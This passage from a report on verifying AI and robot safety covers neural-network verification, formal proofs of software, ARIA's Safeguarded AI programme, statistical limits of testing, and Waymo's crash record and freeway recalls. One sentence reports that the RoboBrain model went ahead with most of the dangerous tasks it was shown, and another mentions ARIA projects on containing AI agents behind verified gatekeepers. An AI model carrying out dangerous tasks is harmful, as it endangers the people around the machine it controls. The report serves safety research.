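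| Recognising objects indoors | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | The label stays the same if the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to the whole image | The label stays the same if the chosen pixels change slightly |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends at least as much on how many inputs can vary, and how far, as on the number of parameters. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to vary. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language and robot models, are harder to verify, so the organisers used versions with very few layers. The RoboBrain model that went ahead with most of the dangerous tasks it was shown has about seven billion parameters, some 90,000 times as many as the larger of the organisers' vision transformers.

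The permitted changes are also tiny. A warehouse robot's camera moves by more than a hundredth of a millimetre whenever the robot crosses a joint in the floor. The people who proposed the problems chose them to suit the tools and the time limits, and sometimes removed the easy ones, so the winner's 94% isn't the chance that a manufacturer's own network would pass.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then usually makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. One network labelled 83.54% of the pictures correctly, and for 66.04% of all the pictures the verifier could also prove that shifting the colour values by up to 2/255 would not change the correct label. When developers trained the same design to withstand shifts of 8/255, or about 3% of the full brightness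 range, these figures fell to 57.19% and 35.49%. A robot that recognised people only 57% of the time would be dangerous, even if many of its correct answers were proven to withstand such shifts.

The verifiers can be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. Some errors come from rounding, because many verifiers model the network with exact numbers, while the computer running it rounds them. The tiny network stays within its limit by 0.5 m/s, so a rounding error in the sixth decimal place doesn't matter there, but it can reverse a verdict when the output is almost exactly at the limit. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

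### The set of images nobody can write down

For a speed controller with one input, *X* is easy to define. For the model that detects people, the engineers would like *X* to contain every image the camera could take of a person in the aisle, but nobody has a formula for that set. They can instead define the set of images that differ by up to 2/255 from one photograph of a crouching worker. A proof for that set covers countless images, but nearly all of them look identical to the photograph, and it doesn't cover an image of the same worker one step to the left.

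*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop on AI safety, describes this as a general limitation. Formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because they usually have no mathematical form. The report also points out that small changes to pixel values are a poor model of the rain, fog and altered scenes that real cameras encounter.

One way round the problem is to put a second network, an image generator, in front of the controller. Ladner and colleagues include an example in which a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator draws the camera's view from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. *X* then has only four dimensions, and a verifier can cover all of it. But the proof holds only for images the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover a baggage cart on the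 taxiway if the generator never learned to draw one.

### From one safe command to a safe journey

A proof about the robot's motion has to include the physics as well as the network, because each command changes the robot's position, which changes the next input. Even if the tiny network is proven never to order more than 1.5 m/s, the robot can still hit a wall at 1 m/s.

Assume that the robot reaches the commanded speed instantly and measures the distance again every Δ*t* seconds. The next distance is then

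*x*′ = *x* − *f*(*x*)Δ*t*

The tiny network's speed is never greater than *x*. If Δ*t* is 0.1 s, the robot covers at most a tenth of the remaining distance in each step, so it keeps getting closer to the wall but never touches it. But if the computer freezes for two seconds when the robot is 0.8 m away and moving at 0.8 m/s, the robot would travel 1.6 m in that time, so it hits the wall. The network and the proof about its output are the same in both cases.

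Real robots also take time to brake, their wheels slip, and people walk towards them. Reachability analysis can account for all this. It starts with every position and speed the robot might have and calculates the set it could reach after one step, then two, and so on. CORA, another tool in the competition, can do this for a car that must keep a safe distance for a fixed period. However, each calculated set has to be slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. If every step enlarges the set by 5%, it is about 130 times too large after a hundred steps, or ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second. Long before then, the set would probably include a collision that cannot happen.

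The argument about the wall avoids this by proving a single step for every starting distance. If *x* is above zero now, it will be above zero at the next step, and therefore at every later one. Barrier functions in safety filters use the same reasoning. The hard part is finding a property that every step preserves. The competition's examples are still small, with two to six numbers describing the machine's state. In the drone problem, the proposers also replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, to suit the verifiers. A proof about that system applies to the approximation, so someone still has to show how far a real drone departs from it.

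### Proofs of the software around the model

Most of the warehouse robot's code is conventional. Every instruction in it has an exact meaning, so engineers can write proofs about it without a formula for what a person looks like. The obstacle was long the labour these proofs required, but they now take much less. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system and the best-known example, took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code. That works out to 435 lines of code per person-year.

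Formally verified software has held up in at least one demanding trial. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the updated plan of a British research programme, seL4 and other verified components protected real systems, including a helicopter with a crew, against professional attackers.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the firm Theorem. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 1.5 million per library, which is far more than anyone will read.

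*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains why nobody needs to read proofs written by an AI model. A proof checker, a small and carefully verified program, goes through each step and rejects any that doesn't follow. If the proof fails the check, the model has to try again. This makes writing proofs an unusually safe task to give to an unreliable model.

The libraries came from a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running small test programs on huge numbers of random inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs for 239 of these test programs. They show that, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, each compiled program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote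 into the code).

That is a strong result, because many attacks rely on memory errors and no amount of random testing could cover every file of up to 64 megabytes. But the proofs cover only the parts of a library that the test programs use. They also don't show that the output is correct unless an assertion checks it, so an image decoder could return every picture upside down and still satisfy the property. Finally, the proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, and a robot with another type of processor runs different machine code, which needs its own proof.

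Verification companies are working on other processors. In October 2026 the security firm Zellic published a machine-checked proof covering everything a Linux process does while it runs one program on x86, the type of processor in most office computers. Zellic believes the proof is the first of its kind (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Like Anthropic's proofs, it covers the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

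A proof checker doesn't check whether the engineers proved the right thing. For example, it would accept a proof that the warehouse robot stops whenever its scanner reports a negative distance. Scanners never report negative distances, so the statement is true even of a robot with no brakes. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a more realistic case, in which an Anthropic engineer had a model translate part of the company's software into a formal language and look for faults. This led to sixteen sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs. But a proof about the translation holds for the real program only if the translation is faithful, and they argue that specifying and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce.

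Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but takes little comfort from hearing that somebody has verified a system, because people mean many different things by it and verified systems can still have bugs. A buyer of the warehouse robot would therefore need to know which properties the manufacturer had proved, for which code, and under which assumptions. For the emergency stop, a proof that the code has no memory errors would be welcome, but the buyer would also want a proof that the stop command reaches the brakes within a fixed time.

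### The guaranteed safe AI programme

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from software to everything an AI system does in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed combining three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The result is a quantitative guarantee, such as

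*P*(harm | world model *M*, system *f*) ≤ ε

where ε might be one in ten million per year of use. The specification can also compare the system with doing nothing, a form that Ammann gives as an example. This would matter for the hospital robot that carries blood, since doing nothing can also cause harm.

The bound holds if the world model is right, the specification captures the harm and the proof is correct. Critics of the approach doubt that anyone can supply such a model, specification and proof for a system that matters.

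A world model of a warehouse can include the robot's mass, its brakes and the walking speed of the staff, but physical models are always incomplete. This one will probably omit the oil on the floor, the visiting children or the forklifts in the shortcut that Delgrange imagined. Proponents reply that an incomplete model is enough if it is conservative. For example, it doesn't have to predict where a person will go if it allows for every path the person could take. Ammann's programme calls for a modelling language that also represents uncertainty nobody can put a probability on, so that the proof has to hold for a whole family of possible worlds. During use, monitors would compare the model with sensor data. Similarly, Delgrange would have the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has collected data there.

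As with the safety filter, more cautious assumptions restrict the robot more. If the model also allows for people who run at 5 m/s, the distance the robot needs at 1 m/s grows from 1.36 m to 3.4 m. A model that allowed for everything physically possible would hardly let the robot move.

The family of worlds can still leave out something relevant, which limits how much the final number means. Suppose the proof bounds the yearly risk of a serious injury at one in ten million, and the engineers are 99% sure that their model covers everything relevant. The yearly risk could still be as high as about 1%, because the proof guarantees nothing if the model is incomplete. Making the proof ten times stricter would barely lower that figure, so the engineers should spend their time on the model. I would take a small risk bound seriously only if it came with an equally careful estimate of the chance that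 the model is wrong.

Writing the specification is even harder. *Science of Safe AI* found no single concise definition of safety among its participants, who agreed that harm depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water does more harm in the home of somebody who needs assistance than in a laboratory. Delgrange suggests "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions" as a specification for a delivery robot, which a verifier could use. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so the robot could deliver the package next year and still meet the specification. It could also meet the specification after passing a few centimetres from a worker on a ladder and startling them into a fall, because no collision occurred.

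The engineers could add a deadline and a rule about ladders. Proponents can also say that no general definition of harm is needed, because a narrower condition is often enough to prevent a particular harm. If the robot never comes within two metres of a ladder, nobody has to define "startled". Like narrowing the task, this works for known hazards, provided the robot can recognise a ladder. For other hazards, a developer could use a learned model to classify outcomes as harmful or not, but the proof would then show that the robot meets the model's criteria, which may be wrong.

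Ammann largely accepts that the difficulty moves to this point. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine closely. Her programme therefore funds tools that expose hidden assumptions and awkward cases. It also treats the acceptable level of risk as a choice in which the people affected should have a say. A warehouse owner and the staff who walk its aisles may well prefer different values of ε, and a proof cannot determine which value to choose.

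The remaining doubt is about proof itself, because current verifiers cannot come close to handling the largest robot models. The proponents' best answer is to check what the large model produces instead of proving anything about the model. For example, a model might plan the routes of 500 robots for the next ten minutes. Finding a good plan is hard, but a short program can confirm that no two robots will be in the same stretch of aisle at the same time, and reject the plan otherwise. For machines, Ammann describes an arrangement close to the Simplex architecture, with a proof that covers all of it.

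Another option is to have AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check, such as the barrier function. I think these replies largely succeed for plans, programs and simple physical limits, but they don't extend to perception. The route checker can confirm that the robots will stay clear of each other, but to keep them clear of people it needs the people's positions, which come from the scanner or from the camera model that nobody can verify.

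*Toward High-Assurance AI* distinguishes claims about execution (the robot really is running the version that the engineers checked), claims about a bounded property (its speed stays below 1.5 m/s) and claims about safety in the real world. According to the paper, none of the techniques it would combine is ready for use with the most advanced systems. Most of the proofs described here support claims about bounded properties. To claim that nobody will be hurt, a manufacturer also needs evidence about the warehouse and the people in it.

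### Where Britain's Safeguarded AI programme stands

The most substantial attempt to build all this is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers". In April 2025, nine research teams joined to work on quantitative guarantees for such fields, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

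AI then advanced faster than the plan had assumed. The programme had intended to pay a dedicated team to develop machine learning for its own purposes, but it cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to software tools for modelling and proof.

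The programme has since moved away from physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical processes, but existing projects will run to completion. The agency had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI, assuming that developers might not release the riskiest models openly. It now considers that assumption false. A gatekeeper can't protect people from a model that anyone can download. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and wants to strengthen society's defences instead.

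The main application is now cybersecurity. ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In autumn 2026, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page advertised a call for further teams, offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. Under the call, testers using AI tools would attack the finished products. This is a sensible addition to a proof, because an attacker may find what the mathematical model left out.

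The shift to cybersecurity suits the method because the world model can be a description of a processor, the specification can be the absence of memory errors, and AI systems have already written such proofs. A robot maker would benefit from a verified firewall or a verified stop controller. But success in cybersecurity would provide little evidence that anyone can model a warehouse full of people or define the harms they might suffer. Ammann's plan still lists robots in human environments among the possible uses, and leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's final year.

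## What tests and operating records can show

A manufacturer can run robots in a warehouse full of people and count how often something goes wrong, without modelling the warehouse or the people. Counting gives "verifiable" a weaker meaning than proof does, because it shows that the robot very probably hits people less often than a stated limit, not that it can never hit anyone. But the evidence can include conditions that a mathematical model might leave out, such as oil on the floor or visiting children, if they occur during the count.

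### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose the robot's stop fails with probability *p* each time someone steps in front of it, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the testers see no failures, they can reject any value of *p* that would have made such a clean result very unlikely. With the usual threshold of 5%, the largest value they can't reject satisfies

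(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the stop fails at most once in 1,000 approaches. The same rule works for hours or miles.

The 95% confidence level means that a robot with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have less than a 5% chance of completing *n* trials without a failure. It is not the probability that this particular robot is safe, which also depends on what the engineers had good reason to believe before the test.

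The manufacturer needs 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show that the robot has at most one per million hours, the upper limit for performance level *d*. A single robot running day and night would take about 340 years. The fleet of 500, at 4,000 hours a year each, would take eighteen months, but twenty prototypes running continuously would take 17 years. The manufacturer can therefore collect the evidence in a reasonable time only by selling the robots first. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the fleet would then need 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million.

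The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the robot stays the same throughout, and that somebody notices every failure. Failures of a stop function are hard to notice, because a robot with a broken stop looks normal until a person walks in front of it. An operator can therefore count three million hours without an accident as hours without a dangerous failure only if something regularly checks the stop.

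Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the 2013 rate) without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. The table gives the paper's results for this and two more demanding claims, all at 95% confidence.

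| Claim | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The cars do no worse than humans (if no such event occurs) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The cars do better than humans, if their true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The 275 million miles are a minimum, and even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test. It would have a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death, and a car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance. The human benchmark can also change, as it did when it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that once matched human drivers could later be less safe than they are.

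### Reliability that testing cannot reach

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft controls, which might have to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that failure rate, one copy of a system would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

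Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a day, but aircraft controls receive ten or more a second, so there is little time to save.

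Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much confidence a clean record deserves. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing and the observer had no earlier opinion of it. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year. To show that a program has an even chance of lasting another billion hours, somebody would first have to observe it running for that long without failing.

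They also found that debugging gives diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are removed first. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A test team has almost no chance of encountering any particular such fault, but thousands of customers may between them encounter several every year.

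The target for the warehouse robot's stop is at least a thousand times easier than an aircraft's, so the argument doesn't rule out showing that the stop meets it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier paper. What anyone can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for.

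### Making fewer hours count for more

Engineers usually have some evidence about a program before they test it, and that evidence can reduce the hours of testing they need. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, a prior belief counts as *b* extra hours of failure-free running. After *t*₀ hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another *b* + *t*₀ hours without one. If the target is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, *b* has to be 999,000, so the engineers would need to be almost as confident before the test as they hoped to be after it.

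The belief therefore needs strong support, for example from earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a company's method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe robots, the eleventh still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. The calculation assumes that the new robot belongs to the same family as the old ones, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) regard expert judgement as unavoidable here and want experts to state their confidence in each claim, so that others can treat it cautiously.

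A thousand simulated robots running at ten times real speed would complete 3 million test hours in less than two weeks. Those hours count as evidence only if the simulator produces the situations that cause failures, in roughly the right proportions, and software can recognise the failures. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had eased the shortage of test hours but had shifted the doubt to these two conditions. If the simulated floor is never oily, for example, 3 million hours on it provide no evidence about how the robots handle oil. *Science of Safe AI* adds that testers lack good measures of how much of the real world their tests have covered.

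Testers can also stage the hardest situations. Suppose one approach in 10,000 involves a person crouching behind a blind corner. If the robot passes 3,000 staged versions without a failure, it fails at most once in 1,000 of them, so this situation causes at most one failure in 10 million ordinary approaches. Showing the same thing with ordinary approaches alone would take 30 million of them. The staged result depends on the one-in-10,000 estimate being right and on the staged corners being as hard as the real ones. Testers can also only stage situations they have thought of.

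Finally, a manufacturer can count less severe events, which happen more often. In Kalra and Paddock's figures, supporting a claim about injuries takes about one-seventieth as many miles as supporting one about deaths. A warehouse could count how often a robot comes within 20 cm of someone. Such counts help predict severe accidents only if the ratio of minor to severe events stays roughly constant, and a new kind of machine may have a different ratio from the one it replaces.

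### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest operating record of this kind belongs to Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's own analysis found that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

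For its own cars, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the US road-safety regulator, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. It also raises the injury-crash figures for human drivers, because the regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

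The table gives some of the results as numbers of crashes. The totals in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and are approximate.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
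| Injury, front-to-rear collisions | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be smaller, at about 74%. But Waymo applies no such correction to crashes in which an airbag inflated, and those were also 82% less frequent, so the main finding doesn't depend on the correction.

The comparison is between Waymo's cars and all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones and those in old cars. That suits the question of whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but it doesn't show that the cars outperform a sober, attentive person. The age of the human-driven cars doesn't seem to explain the result. In an insurance study of 25 million miles that Waymo cites, its cars had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The human figures aren't adjusted for the time of day, although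 late-night driving is more dangerous. None of the cities has much snow.

Waymo publishes the underlying data, and outsiders have reached a similar but less dramatic conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, decided for itself which crashes a human driver would probably have had to report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), although in Austin Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they count different crashes and include eighteen more months of driving.

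The record shows very little about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of the 275 million miles they calculated were needed. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare deaths separately and includes them with serious injuries.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is indirect evidence that it would avoid many deaths that humans cause, but driverless cars might also kill people in ways that human drivers don't.

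The serious-injury figures also show the difficulty of using less severe events to estimate how often serious ones occur. About one in 18 injury crashes was serious with human drivers, compared with about one in 61 with Waymo. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted ten serious ones instead of the actual three. The same method could underestimate serious crashes for a car that handles ordinary traffic well but occasionally makes a grave mistake at high speed.

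Waymo pools the 271.3 million miles from all its software and hardware releases because dividing them by release would leave too few miles for each. It points out that researchers also pool data on automatic emergency braking, even across manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the technology has reduced injuries so far, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the latest release is safe.

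Over five million miles, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes, and Waymo averages between three and four. If a new release has four in its first five million miles, it is clearly still better than human drivers. But a release twice as dangerous as its predecessors would average about seven, and the change would go undetected about two times in three. Even a release as dangerous as a human driver would have no serious-injury crashes over that distance more than a third of the time. Waymo therefore approves releases based on tests of each one and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), rather than on these figures.

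### Closed lanes and police signals

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways on 11 November because its cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

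Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The company was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it filed the recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

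None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which excludes freeways and counts only crashes. Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. But three incursions without a collision are weak evidence that incursions are harmless. Even if half of all incursions caused a collision, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three in a row caused none.

*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the company drove millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads before opening freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In simulation, it varied the surroundings and the behaviour of other road users. It also worked out procedures with the California Highway Patrol. The later incidents suggest that this testing either left out some kinds of closure or represented them badly.

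The failure rate depends on which construction zones are counted. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents at closed freeway construction zones that led to an earlier pause and recall. In May 2026, Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* quoted the company's figure of more than 10,000 construction zones a day. At that pace, the cars would encounter 1.8 million zones in six months, and 13 incidents would be about one per 140,000 zones. But most of those zones were presumably on ordinary streets. If only one in 1,000 was a closed section of freeway, the cars failed at about one in 140 of the closed sections.

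An average over all driving gives little weight to situations like this, however badly the cars handle them. The failures are also systematic because every car in the fleet runs much the same software, and three of them entered the same closure. With human drivers, one person's confusion doesn't make the next more likely to misread the same signs.

The number of recalls is a poor measure for comparing companies. Waymo's recalls show that its cars had a defect serious enough to correct, and that somebody noticed it. A company that monitors its cars poorly might issue fewer recalls.

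### Robots at work and in homes

A warehouse robot has no meter for people's exposure to danger. To turn accident reports into a rate, somebody must also record how many hours people spent within the robot's reach, and whether it was working, under repair or switched off. A table of accidents would show "two" for two injuries in a year whether they happened in the fleet of 500 or among ten robots, but the rate would be one per million robot hours in the fleet and one per 20,000 among the ten, which is fifty times as high. Minor injuries from robots at home, such as a bruised toe, may never appear in any statistics.

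Robot recalls have the same weakness as Waymo's, because they also depend on who is looking for faults. A recall can still be very informative about the type of failure. If a maker withdraws a kitchen robot because its gripper stays clamped during a power cut, every competitor can test for that fault the next day, without waiting to learn how often it occurs.

Much of the evidence about learned robot models therefore comes from controlled tests. These tests are usually small, like the ten obstacle courses that the delivery robot completed with a safety filter. Even 180 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below 1.7%, and that limit is about 40,000 times the rate that level *d* allows for the warehouse robot's stop.

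Small tests are better at showing what makes a model worse. A team can change one condition at a time, running the same task in normal and then dim light, or with a familiar box and then a shiny one. Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time in normal light and 85% in dim light. The team needs about 140 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten conditions would take 1,400 runs, or nearly three weeks of working days at five minutes per run. This is practical, and the results show where to narrow the operating conditions, for instance by keeping the robot out of an unlit aisle. They don't show how the robot handles a shiny box in dim light unless the team tests that combination.

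These tests also measure single attempts, whereas a robot at work has to keep succeeding for months while its joints wear and its camera gets dirty. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats moving from successful attempts to sustained work as a separate problem. A robot that succeeds in 99% of its grasps would still fail about ten times a day if it made 1,000 grasps daily.

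### When a changed system needs a new record

Each of these counts describes one system in particular conditions. If the warehouse fleet installs a new model every week, each version runs for about 38,000 hours. A week without a dangerous failure then shows only that such failures occur less than 8 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is within level *a*, the lowest. After ten years of such weeks, the manufacturer would have 20 million hours in total but still only 38,000 on the version in use.

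A correction to a known fault also counts as a change. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, so even a small correction can make a long operating record invalid as evidence. A correction may also fail, as happened with Waymo's freeway service. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that the company paused the service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handled construction zones and began to resume it on 29 July. Just over three months later, three cars entered the closure on Route 101.

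It would be excessive to restart the count of operating hours after every change. As with a security patch, if the manufacturer can show that a new route-planning model cannot affect the stop, the hours from before the change still count as evidence about the stop. But if the new routes bring the robot close to people more often, those hours no longer count as evidence about collisions.

If a change affects the model that detects people, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recorded images. Where both give the same answer, the new version is wrong only if the old one was too, so the engineers can concentrate on the images where the answers differ. But a robot that reacts differently once will soon be in a different place, receiving images that the recordings don't contain. Agreement on recordings is therefore weaker evidence for a model that steers the robot than for one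 that only raises an alarm.

The operating conditions also have to stay the same. Three million hours without an incident in a closed warehouse provide very little evidence about how safe a robot would be in a furniture store full of customers, even if the software is identical. The manufacturer could carry over what it learned about brake wear, but would need a new record of how the robot behaves around toddlers.

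All this is harder if a robot learns on its own from the boxes it handles. If each of the 500 robots changed its own stop-related model weekly, each version would have a separate record of about 77 hours. Even if a version ran for its whole week without a dangerous failure, the manufacturer couldn't rule out a rate of one every 26 hours.

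## Every step: from first requirements to withdrawal

Operating hours are evidence about only one stage of a robot's life. Before the warehouse fleet has any, its manufacturer has settled the requirements, the training data and the tests, and a mistake in any of them may not affect the record until a child runs down the aisle. The Commission wanted safety that somebody could verify at every step. It never gave a full list of the steps, but the table uses nine.

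| Step | Claim to verify | Possible evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The specification covers everyone who may be in the aisles and all foreseeable misuse | Hazard list, site visits, accident reports on similar machines | Warehouse staff and an outside safety engineer |
| Data | The training images show the people, clothing and lighting the robot will meet | Image counts by height, posture and lighting; the origin of each batch | An auditor with access to the images |
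| Training | The model came from the approved data and method | Training log, a repeat of the training run | An engineer from another team |
| Integration | The model still works on the robot's own camera and computer, and cannot affect the stop | Repeat tests on the robot, wiring and software diagrams | A test laboratory |
| Testing | The robot meets its specification, and the tests endanger nobody | Results on new images and with dummies, a risk assessment of the test site | A test laboratory |
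| Release | The evidence is good enough for this warehouse at this speed | The safety case, results from the first few robots | An independent assessor or public authority |
| Operation | The robot stays within its operating conditions and performs as well as it did in tests | Near-miss records, monthly tests with dummies | The customer's safety officer |
| Update | The new version is at least as safe, and the old one can return | Both versions' results on the same tests, a rehearsed rollback | The laboratory that tested the first version |
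| Withdrawal | No robot works on without security updates, and retired robots hold no footage or passwords | Serial-number records, inspection of erased memory | The customer and any second-hand buyer |

The manufacturer holds most of this evidence. A customer can push a dummy in front of the robot, but can't tell which images the manufacturer used for training. *Toward High-Assurance AI* calls the difference between what developers claim and what outsiders can verify the "integrity gap". Naming a checker for every row therefore achieves little unless the checker also has a right to see the evidence.

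Manufacturers can easily neglect withdrawal because it earns them nothing. Suppose the warehouse replaces twenty robots after six years and sells the old ones to a furniture store. If the manufacturer doesn't know about the sale, it can't send patches or warn the new owner that nobody checked whether the robots are safe to use around customers.

### A small safety case for the robot

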